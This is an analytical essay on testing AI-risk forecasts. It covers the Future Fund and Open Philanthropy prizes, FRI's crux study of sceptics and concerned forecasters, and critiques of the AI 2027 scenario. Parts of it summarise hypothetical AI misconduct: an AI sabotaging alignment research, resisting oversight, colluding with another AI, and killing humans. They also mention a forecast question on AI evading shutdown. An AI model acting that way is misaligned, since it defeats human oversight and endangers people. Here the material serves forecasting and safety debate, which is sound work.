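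A reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view, and that even among the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". The word "collectively" leaves open whether one essay changed one judge's view a lot, or whether several changes cancelled out. Another reader asked whether and how any entry had informed a judge in one of the three promised ways. The announcement had not given those details, and it warned that the judges had liked some entries because they clearly stated a conclusion the judges rejected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that nobody could tell which points had persuaded the judges and which had only clarified a disagreement.

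The lack of explanation also misled people about the funder's own position. Someone commenting on the list of winners was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be deciding, at the worst possible moment, that the problem was less urgent. Schukraft explained that the contest had sought the best challenges to the organisation's views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges.

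The essay on interest rates shows why a prize is hard to interpret without the judges' reasons. Daniel Eth, another commenter, thought it was already obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI. Matthew Barnett defended the essay for testing an obvious theory against precise predictions, but said it had persuaded him less than the everyday observation that investors rarely talk about explosive growth. He also doubted the link to interest rates, since news of powerful AI might make people more eager to invest, which would push rates down. The judges may have learned something about markets from the essay, or valued it as a clearer statement of what they already believed.

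### Arguments that leave the number alone

The Future Fund's main prizes rewarded entrants for changing one of its probability estimates, but many arguments that ought to change a funder's plans leave its probabilities the same. Commenters pointed out that an entrant could not win a threshold prize by proving one of the fund's own suspicions, that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. Beckstead replied that the fund had preferred to start with something it could explain and judge relatively cleanly.

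One commenter pointed out that lowering the estimated chance of catastrophe from 15 to 1.5 per cent would take an extraordinary argument, whereas changing the estimated cost of solving the problem by a factor of ten might be much easier. Either could change the value of a grant by the same factor, but only the change in probability was eligible for the $1.5 million prize.

Changing the reasons behind a forecast can matter just as much as changing the number. Another commenter compared two people who both put the chance of an AI takeover at 50 per cent. One has no idea what will happen and picks the midpoint. The other sees a 50 per cent chance that the following theory is right: more capable AI ends in disaster unless its developers align it extremely well. Only the second has a reason to favour locking down AI development until people know more. An essay that persuaded the first person to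 adopt the second's view would have left the forecast at 50 per cent, but it might have changed the whole grant programme. Open Philanthropy's criteria left more room for such an essay, because it could earn points for clarity and for identifying a crux.

Two people judged the same criticism differently in an older dispute that resurfaced under the Future Fund's announcement. Beckstead relied partly on a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy that gave about an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, using only very general assumptions about how long such projects take. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted expert reviews of the report. Hájek and Strasser, who wrote one of them, thought the headline figure far too precise for such vague inputs, and the economist Robin Hanson thought the model least reliable for low percentiles, which were its main output. Nostalgebraist considered these objections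 devastating because anyone who accepted them would stop using the report to make decisions. Davidson answered that Hájek and Strasser had not argued that the figure was too high or too low. He was right if only changes to the headline figure count, but a figure too vague to guide grants is still a problem for a funder, even if the criticism doesn't change it.

### Persuading the person who awards the prize

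Several would-be entrants said they didn't know what would change Beckstead's mind. Oliver Habryka started writing a case for a higher risk, but got stuck because he thought Beckstead had probably read the same arguments and disagreed for some reason Habryka couldn't see. Beckstead had named the reports he relied on and invited people to dispute their premises, but entrants couldn't tell from the list which reports had influenced him most. Guy Raveh thought it odd to spend so much on changing one person's views instead of finding arguments that would persuade many people.

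Judges also have a motive not to be persuaded if that would mean admitting to a costly mistake. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt the fairness of people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI. They therefore planned a second panel, made up of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) chosen by the company Good Judgment. If this panel thought the fund had wrongly denied someone a threshold prize, the entrant would receive at least $200,000. The panel could add prizes but not overrule the fund, and it would read only entries that had attracted votes or nominations.

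The prize panel might also have started with a different forecast from Beckstead's. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), superforecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13 per cent chance by 2070, on almost the same definition as the Future Fund's. A straight line between Beckstead's figures for 2043 and 2100 gives about 39 per cent by 2070, which is more than four times the odds. If the panel had started with a forecast similar to the superforecasters', an essay that persuaded it to adopt Beckstead's would have shifted it enough to deserve a large prize while telling Beckstead nothing new.

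Superforecasters' records come from short-term questions, as Beckstead and colleagues admitted. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no consistent link between short-term accuracy in the tournament and views of long-term risk. The panel would have been independent of the fund, but there was no good evidence that it would have been more accurate about AGI. Open Philanthropy had no outside panel. It did give FRI a separate $75,000 for the tournament, and it called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

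There is still a good case for letting the funder judge. The prize was meant to improve the fund's own decisions, and outsiders could judge whether an argument was good but not whether it would change how the fund spent its money. Publishing the probabilities and thresholds beforehand also made it harder to dismiss a large shift as minor afterwards, although the fund kept final discretion and only Beckstead could know whether his probability had moved. The cost was also reasonable, since a $1.5 million prize is half a per cent of the budget for a fund that expects to spend $300 million, and it pays for itself if it makes the rest of the money even 1 per cent more effective.

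The prizes produced some work that wouldn't otherwise have existed. One entrant, who writes as porby, said in a comment on Schukraft's first notice that he would almost certainly not have written his essay without a financial incentive, and that he took the time from work unrelated to AI. When he saw another contest, however, he was tempted to hold back information so that his entry would look more original, though he published the information anyway.

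## A study that measured which questions divide two camps

Open Philanthropy never published how far the essays in its contest had moved each judge, but in the same year it paid for a study that measured such shifts directly. FRI, which had run the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, conducted the study in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI and asked them to find the questions whose answers would change their minds most. FRI then calculated which answers would bring the two sides closer and which would drive them further apart.

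The earlier event, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had 169 participants. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who thought the tournament tried to cover too many questions (59) and would have preferred to focus on core cruxes. He also hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise.

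### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited two groups of eleven people. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the 2022 tournament and had argued well for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and FRI expected each of them to put the risk above 10 per cent. Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended many of them.

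Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four more carefully written questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

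The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over the course of the study, the median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 per cent among concerned participants.

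The gap between the medians therefore narrowed by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but little of the change came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another became no more optimistic about the future but moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which FRI's definition doesn't count as a catastrophe.

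Such stubbornness is common even among scientists who agree to work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed such projects. About 34 per cent said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### How much an answer would move one person

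FRI's first measure, the value of information, is how much a forecaster expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast. Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. Each participant gave three probabilities: that U happens, that C happens, and that U happens if C does. FRI calculated the fourth, because a coherent forecaster's two possible future forecasts must average out to the present one:

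P(U if not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)] / [1 − P(C)].

Suppose Erin gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance and C a 50 per cent chance, and would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 30 per cent if C happened. She must then lower it to 10 per cent if C doesn't happen. Frank gives catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and C a 10 per cent chance, and would raise his forecast of catastrophe to 5.5 per cent if C happened. If C doesn't happen, he lowers it to 0.5 per cent.

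The next step is to measure the size of each move. Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms because they think that going from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than going from 15 to 18. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a move from an old forecast p to a new forecast r is

D(r, p) = r log(r / p) + (1 − r) log[(1 − r) / (1 − p)],

with logarithms to base 10. This is how much better the new forecast would score than the old one, on average and under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, if the new one is right. The value of information is the average of the two possible moves, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each is. For Erin it is

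0.5 × 0.0122 + 0.5 × 0.0159 ≈ 0.0141,

and for Frank

0.1 × 0.0216 + 0.9 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.0028.

These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, so FRI compares them with the value of an infallible oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The oracle would be worth 0.217 to Erin but only 0.024 to Frank, who is already nearly certain of the answer. C is therefore worth 6.5 per cent of this maximum to Erin and 11 per cent to Frank. C is worth five times as much to Erin in absolute terms, but it would resolve a larger share of Frank's much smaller uncertainty.

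A question about a terrible event can have no value of information. In an example from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's data and code for the study, a sceptic under the alias Eve gives a 15 per cent chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Her forecast of catastrophe is 3 per cent and would stay there if the attack happened, so the question is not a crux for her.

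### Whether an answer would bring two people together

The value of discrimination is how much two people's disagreement should shrink once they know the answer to a question. FRI measures the disagreement between forecasts p and q in both directions, as D(p, q) + D(q, p). It then calculates the disagreement that would remain after each possible answer, averages the two, and subtracts that average from the current disagreement.

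The average needs a single probability for C, but the two people may give different ones, so FRI takes the geometric mean of their odds. Erin's odds are 1 and Frank's are 1/9, so the combined odds are √(1 × 1/9) = 1/3, or a probability of 25 per cent.

| | Erin | Frank | Gap in percentage points | Gap on FRI's log measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 | 0.265 |
| If C happens | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 | 0.212 |
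| If C doesn't happen | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 | 0.128 |
| Expected afterwards | – | – | 13.25 | 0.149 |

The expected gap falls by 5.75 points, or 30 per cent. On FRI's log measure, the value of discrimination is 0.265 − 0.149 = 0.116, which is 44 per cent of the original disagreement. If C comes true, the gap in points widens, but the log measure shrinks because Frank's odds of catastrophe rise almost sixfold while Erin's don't quite double.

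Each expects the other's forecast to move towards their own. Using her own probability for C, Erin expects Frank's forecast to rise to 3 per cent on average, while hers stays at 20. Using his, Frank expects hers to fall to 12 per cent on average, while his stays at 1. Both can expect this only because they disagree about how likely C is. If they gave C the same probability, neither would expect the other's forecast to move on average, and neither could expect learning the answer to reduce the gap on either measure. A question can bring people together only if it passes both the crux test and the observation test, meaning that its answer matters to at least one of them and that they expect different answers.

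The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) suggested in its online summary that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to reduce the disagreement much, because if one could, they would already disagree less. This isn't mathematically necessary. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves give an example in which one person puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and another at 40, and a single question would remove 99 per cent of the disagreement. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but one gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and the other 44. FRI could have found a question like this for its two camps.

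### The questions that scored highest

It didn't find one. The table below shows the median results for some of the questions, which cover the period to 2030 unless the table gives another date.

| Question | Share of maximum value, concerned | Share of maximum value, sceptics | Expected effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% | closes 5.4% |
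| Will an AI with a robot body assemble a complex model car? | 0.46% | 0.00% | closes 2.8% |
| Will major powers be at war for a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% | closes 2.1% |
| Will the computing power needed for a leading result fall a hundredfold within a month? | 0.06% | 0.00% | closes 1.4% |
| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% | closes 0.6% |
| Will US growth average at least 4% a year? | 0.00% | 0.00% | closes 0.1% |
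| Will world output grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070? | 8.93% | 0.02% | widens 5.3% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0.00% | widens 10.3% |

The question about METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, was the most effective at narrowing disagreement. FRI looked at all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and some version of this question was the strongest crux for 49 of them. Even so, its effect on the median pair, Blake and Yael, was modest. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9 per cent. A positive finding would widen the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A negative finding would narrow it to about 19 points. Their combined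 probability for a positive finding was only 22 per cent.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the expected gap afterwards as 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35 per cent. They take that percentage from the log measure and apply it to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.6 per cent. By either method, the question would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement. It would remove much more for some pairs, such as 23 per cent for two participants called Flint and Riley.

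The groups would converge mainly because the concerned would become less worried if years passed without the dangerous abilities appearing. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1 per cent chance. A positive finding would reassure some of the concerned, since it would show that someone was testing AI systems well enough to notice the danger.

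The question that was worst at bringing people together was also, of those resolving by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group. Riley, who put the risk at 30 per cent, gave a 20 per cent chance that three of the five alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. Riley's own estimate would fall to 15 per cent if they did and rise to about 34 per cent if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001 per cent, wouldn't move in either case. Both expected the researchers to stay worried, so Riley would probably move further from Claire.

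For each side, the best question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This probably reflects more than deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust have become more worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. But it leaves little room for persuasion by outsiders, since the median sceptic gave no weight to what alignment researchers would come to think.

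Several popular topics were minor by FRI's measure. Faster American growth, political polarisation over AI, and a US law requiring testing before release told the median person on each side nothing about the risk. Explosive world growth by 2070 did matter to the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. Two people can therefore argue about whether AI will transform the economy without addressing their main disagreement about the risk.

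An event can matter even if it scores low. The median concerned participant would have lowered their forecast from 25 per cent to 2 if researchers found a convincing theoretical solution to the alignment problem (getting AI systems to want what people want). The value of information was low because that participant gave such a solution only a 5 per cent chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call events like this green flags, and their alarming counterparts red flags. A funder deciding what to research next should look for questions with a high value of information, but one drawing up emergency plans also needs to consider the flags.

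### Why the camps disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides hadn't understood each other or spent enough time on the arguments. The study found moderate evidence against this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments in a way that mostly matched the originals. But a reader of the online summary noticed that the sceptics' version left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

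Another explanation was that the groups expected different things by 2030. They did disagree about many near-term events, but learning the answer to even the strongest question would close only about a twentieth of the gap. FRI didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, so near-term events might matter more in combination.

The evidence better supported the third explanation, that the two groups disagreed about the longer term. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still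 need people, slow progress in robotics, and AI that exists but isn't worth deploying or that people decide not to deploy.

FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the death of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
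| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up to the totals because each is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups agree more about the next thousand years than about this century. How much of that agreement comes from the longer period depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. On the narrow question, the concerned group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Counting the other bad outcomes before 2100 reduces that ratio to less than five, and extending the period reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, counting the other outcomes widens the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the period then narrows it to 10.

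The agreement also matters less for policy than it might seem, because a government that expects disaster in the 2040s would act very differently from one that expects it in the 2700s, even if both give it a 35 per cent chance. Some sceptics said that their low forecasts were worryingly high, and one thought a 1 per cent chance that most of humanity would die should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. For that person, those two forecasts don't differ on the decision test, despite the large gap between them on the headline test.

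The last explanation was that the camps had different general worldviews. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would require a long chain of things to go wrong. The concerned thought that smarter species tend to wipe out others and that survival would require a long chain of things to go right. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of going wrong. The risk of extinction is about 3 per cent (0.5⁵) if all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, but about 97 per cent if all five must go right for humanity to survive. A dispute about any one step would then matter much less than a dispute about which description fits.

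Rosenberg and colleagues add that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the online summary replied that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group reason the same way about other subjects. Otherwise, it might be special pleading for one idea. Another commenter thought the burden of proof explained the difference, because people who predict a break with history need a theory of why it will happen, while sceptics can point to the historical record. A third agreed but thought this didn't excuse the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. That is a fair objection, though those records are for short-term questions.

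### How far to trust the numbers

The study can't show what experts or forecasters in general believe, because it had only twenty-two participants, chosen for their opposing views. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that many of their questions were too close together to rank reliably, although the rankings of the concerned group's top few were more reliable than most. They dropped thirteen sets of answers, about 2 per cent, because the probabilities were logically inconsistent.

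Forecasts also changed with how long people thought. The median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance of a positive finding on the METR question in the ten-minute version, but 25 per cent in the hour-long version, which had almost the same wording. When FRI asked what the risk would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, the same group's median was 37 per cent after ten minutes and 17 per cent after an hour, which meant that the incidents went from raising the group's estimate of the risk to lowering it.

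It is also unclear whether people can predict how they will change their minds. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't affect their forecasts much, yet several lowered their forecasts during the study because policymakers had started paying attention. The two sides may also imagine different events when they consider the same question. If they are asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a trivial incident that only technically counts. Their answers would then differ partly because they interpreted the question differently.

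A list of cruxes shows how far each event would move a forecast, but not what causes the event or which other events come with it, so even perfect answers would leave out something important. Suppose ten questions would each close 5 per cent of a gap on their own. If each removes 5 per cent of whatever disagreement remains, together they close 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But if all ten depend on a single fact, such as whether AI can improve itself, the second to tenth answers may add almost nothing. FRI says that it doesn't know how its questions are correlated and that it would like to study the different stories people hold within each camp. A scenario contains improbable detail, but it does describe how one event leads to another.

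### Which camp has forecast better so far

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a later version of the research published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, covers two studies. According to the abstract on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, neither group changed its long-term estimates in either study, but participants committed in advance to cruxes that would sway them by 2030.

By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall. Both groups had expected too little AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were further off. According to a Longterm Wiki summary written by a language model, superforecasters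 had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI results that came about, and specialists 24.6 per cent. The Olympiad gold that won Yudkowsky his bet came in 2025, whereas superforecasters in the tournament had expected it in 2035 and specialists in 2030.

These results count against the sceptics' expectation of slow progress, but only weakly against their view of the risk. Specialists and superforecasters aren't the same groups as the concerned and the sceptics. A journal article on the tournament reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. If so, a short-term score is weak evidence about the belief that sets them apart.

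The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) newer expert panel has the same difficulty. *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey that tracks forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In early results, the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast and how large they would be. One question in the fifth round, in February 2026, was when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that FRI's short summary of the answers gave a very different impression from its full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the matter.

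The panel's rounds so far don't show whether the concerned or the sceptics forecast better. Comparing its groups would tell us little about this, because they reflect people's expertise rather than how much danger they see. The 2023 study will allow a more direct comparison when most of its questions resolve in 2030. Researchers will also be able to check whether participants change their forecasts by as much as they said they would.

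## How the authors of AI 2027 sorted errors, bets and objections

FRI had its participants look for the questions that divided them. AI 2027 instead offered strangers money to find faults in its scenario, with different amounts for different kinds of fault. Setting those amounts meant deciding publicly which objections mattered.

### The story and its two endings

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often do it badly. To avoid singling out a real company, the scenario uses a fictional leading American developer, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, and *AI 2027* measures that help as research uplift. An uplift of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and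 a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

By April 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, and China has stolen the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AI then takes over the rest of the research. About a year after automating coding, the company has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

The AI develops goals that conflict with its makers' goals. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging alignment research, and someone leaks a memo to the New York Times. With China a few months behind, a committee of officials and company people votes on whether to slow down.

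In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing. The AI builds successors that share its goals, and people put it in charge of almost everything because it is so capable and any country that refuses will fall behind. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal that looks like peace between the two countries but serves only the AIs. In 2030, when the AIs can survive without human help, they kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI. It ends up with an AI that does what people want, though nobody could be confident of that beforehand.

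The team wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they added the hopeful ending partly so that readers wouldn't overestimate how certain they were of disaster. They also tried to write a version in which humanity gets more than two or three months to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the geopolitics believable.

### What the authors expected to get wrong

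The first footnote of AI 2027 called the story "something like our mode", as one of its authors pointed out in a comment on *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The authors were most confident about the period up to the end of 2026, for which they mainly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In their scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything in about a year, 2027, but they thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

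On the page describing its tabletop exercise, a four-hour game about the development of AGI, AI Futures Project puts the limit of its confidence slightly later. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team thinks governments are unlikely to intervene heavily before anyone has automated research engineering, and that no company is likely to have good enough security to keep China out. After that, the team expects governments to consider extreme moves, and different groups of players reach very different endings, including a few world wars.

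Both of those reasons would apply about equally well if the months before automated research came in 2031, so the team is calling the situation robust, not its date.

The authors expected to get much of the endings wrong. Lifland said they had tried to give their most likely guess on some points, including timelines, misalignment and government involvement. They filled in other details, such as the bioweapon and the AI's particular goals, without expecting to be right. They think an AI that runs everything and doesn't share human goals could get rid of people in many ways.

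### What each kind of criticism was worth

The team announced its programme of bets and bounties along with the scenario.

| What the critic does | What the team offers |
|---|---|
| Finds an error | $100 |
| Changes the team's mind on an important forecast, so that it would have written a substantially different scenario | At least $250 |
| Writes a high-quality alternative scenario | $2,500 |
| Disagrees about a forecast | A bet, if the two sides can agree on one |

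A critic earns $100 for finding an error, whether or not anything in the story depends on it. To earn $250, the critic has to pass the story test, with the authors as judges. The Future Fund had published the exact probabilities that would win its prizes, but this offer sets no threshold for "substantially" different.

AI 2027 offers its largest payment for a good rival scenario, ten times the minimum for changing the team's mind. A critic can earn it even if the team still prefers its own version. Writing a scenario takes far more work than finding a mistake, and it requires the critic to say what would happen instead, which most objections leave out.

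At least one award didn't fit neatly into these grades. Kokotajlo and Lifland promised $500 to titotal, a critic who had found several mistakes in the model behind their timelines. They said his critique wouldn't overturn their main conclusion or move their overall median much. Lifland later added that the resulting changes might plausibly move the median significantly.

### Objections the team could absorb

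The first long reply to critics, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, came out a few weeks after the scenario. One of the critics was Azeem Azhar, who had calculated that President Trump's tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI data centre by 15 to 17 per cent or more. The team accepted the figure and thought it might delay AGI by a few months at most. The computing power behind the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a developer makes up for a 17 per cent rise in costs in

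ln 1.17 / ln 4 ≈ 0.11 years,

or about six weeks.

This calculation treats the tariff as a single loss, after which growth continues as before. A shock that slowed growth would do much more damage. If computing power doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a sixteenfold increase would take four years instead of two. The team admitted that a full recession might matter more, but it expected economic trouble to take a fixed percentage off the trend and leave the exponential growth intact. Whether Azhar's objection is minor therefore depends on how tariffs affect investment over several years, which the figure of 15 to 17 per cent doesn't measure.

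The team also thought its overall picture would hold if AI turned out to be bad at manipulating people. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova had debated this ability on their podcast. Silver said that good poker players don't let opponents manipulate them, and Konnikova replied that this is easier in poker, where you know that everyone is trying to manipulate you. The race ending does seem possible without much persuasion, since people have other reasons to hand over power.

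An exchange with Wei Dai suggests that persuasion matters more to the slowdown ending. Dai asked why Agent-4, the AI whose misalignment the staff discover, wouldn't fight back when they lock its shared memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection but kept the plot. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out, or that an escape might be too risky. He added that if Agent-4 could get its way by persuasion, the result would look like the race ending, so perhaps Dai's point counted against the slowdown ending. The team can therefore say that the main story doesn't depend on AIs being good at persuasion, while accepting that strong persuasion would make the hopeful slowdown ending harder to believe.

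Anton Leicht argued that AI progress will slow down as AI becomes more important, because start-ups turn into cautious corporate suppliers, serving customers uses chips that researchers need, and the public turns hostile. The AI 2027 team agreed that these effects were real and important, but answered that most of the development in its scenario happens in private, before the effects have had time to build up. Leicht had expected this answer and replied that investors won't keep putting in more money unless they see successful products. The team thought private demonstrations would satisfy investors for the year it needed, and pointed out that Safe Superintelligence had a $30 billion valuation without having made a product. The team may well be right that investors would wait a year, but its answer would be much harder to believe if the scenario needed them to wait ten.

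### Newman's bottleneck and Greenblatt's reply

Steve Newman questioned whether the takeoff would take only a year. His *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* explains how the team reached that estimate. The team first estimated how long human researchers would need for each stage without AI help or more computing power, then how much AI would speed them up. The milestones include a superhuman AI researcher, which does the job of the best human researcher faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, and a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human researcher.

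| Stage | Median time for humans alone | Research uplift at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 |

The stages add up to about 117 years, though Newman warns that adding medians isn't strictly valid. Dividing each stage's time by its uplift gives 0.68 + 0.76 + 0.38 ≈ 1.8 years. If the uplift instead grows exponentially with progress through each stage, reaching the team's figure of 2,000 at superintelligence, the total is about ten months.

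Amdahl's law is a rule from computing about how much you gain by speeding up part of a process. If AI does a share f of the work s times faster, and the rest goes at its old pace, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f / s].

The effect is severe when s is large. The table below applies the law to the last stage in Newman's account, where everything AI can accelerate goes 250 times faster.

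| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | Overall uplift | Time for 95 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 5 months |
| 1% | 72 | 16 months |
| 5% | 19 | 5 years |
| 10% | 10 | 10 years |

Newman thought such leftover tasks were very likely. Besides running experiments, people doing AI research collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others. The team had already considered a version of this objection, imagining an AI that can't speed up the half of researchers' time spent carrying out experiments, but chooses much better experiments and so still more than doubles the pace of progress. Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but real research has many parts, and being good at one won't always make up for being slow at another.

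He also worried that the team's evidence came mostly from benchmarks of tidy software tasks, which may be a poor guide to performance on messier work. His other worry was that big projects nearly always take longer than people expect, even when they try to allow for this (Hofstadter's law).

The team endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He considers pure mathematics, on the assumption that it needs no computing power. He expects that if we made a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians and ran them all at a thousand times human speed, mathematics would advance more than a thousand times faster. He thinks Newman's arguments apply to this case at least as much as to AI research, so they must be missing something.

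He then answers them in turn. The variety of tasks doesn't matter once a superhuman AI researcher exists, because by definition it can do, or learn to do, whatever the best humans can. For the same reason, no hard-to-automate tasks remain, so Amdahl's law doesn't apply. The narrowness of the benchmarks affects when a superhuman coder arrives but not what happens afterwards. Hofstadter's law should slow humans and AI alike, so it cancels out of the ratio between them. It might still apply to the estimates of how long humans alone would take, but those are already quite long.

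Greenblatt thought computing power could be a bottleneck, since AI researchers need to run experiments on a limited number of chips. For him, the important question was how far better judgment could make up for this. He guessed that the median employee at an AI company uses computing power a tenth as effectively as the best one. An AI that surpasses the best employee by twice that gap would then use it 10² = 100 times as effectively as that employee. He considered this extrapolation reasonable because returns to skill don't seem to diminish within the human range, but nobody has observed what happens beyond it.

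Newman supposed that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 per cent of the work, and that AI is little better than people at ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1 per cent of the work, so AI can't make the research more than 100 times faster. Greenblatt answered that superhuman AI researchers run thirty times faster than people, so they would finish the ten activities in a thirtieth of the time even if they did them no better. That raises the limit to 3,000. Newman objected that speed doesn't help if the work is too poor to use, and that very fast AIs might be worthless if they choose bad experiments, but such AIs wouldn't count as superhuman AI researchers.

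Much of the dispute turned out to be about the meaning of "AI researcher". Newman had taken it to mean someone with that job title, while Greenblatt took it to cover practically everything involved in producing better AI. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

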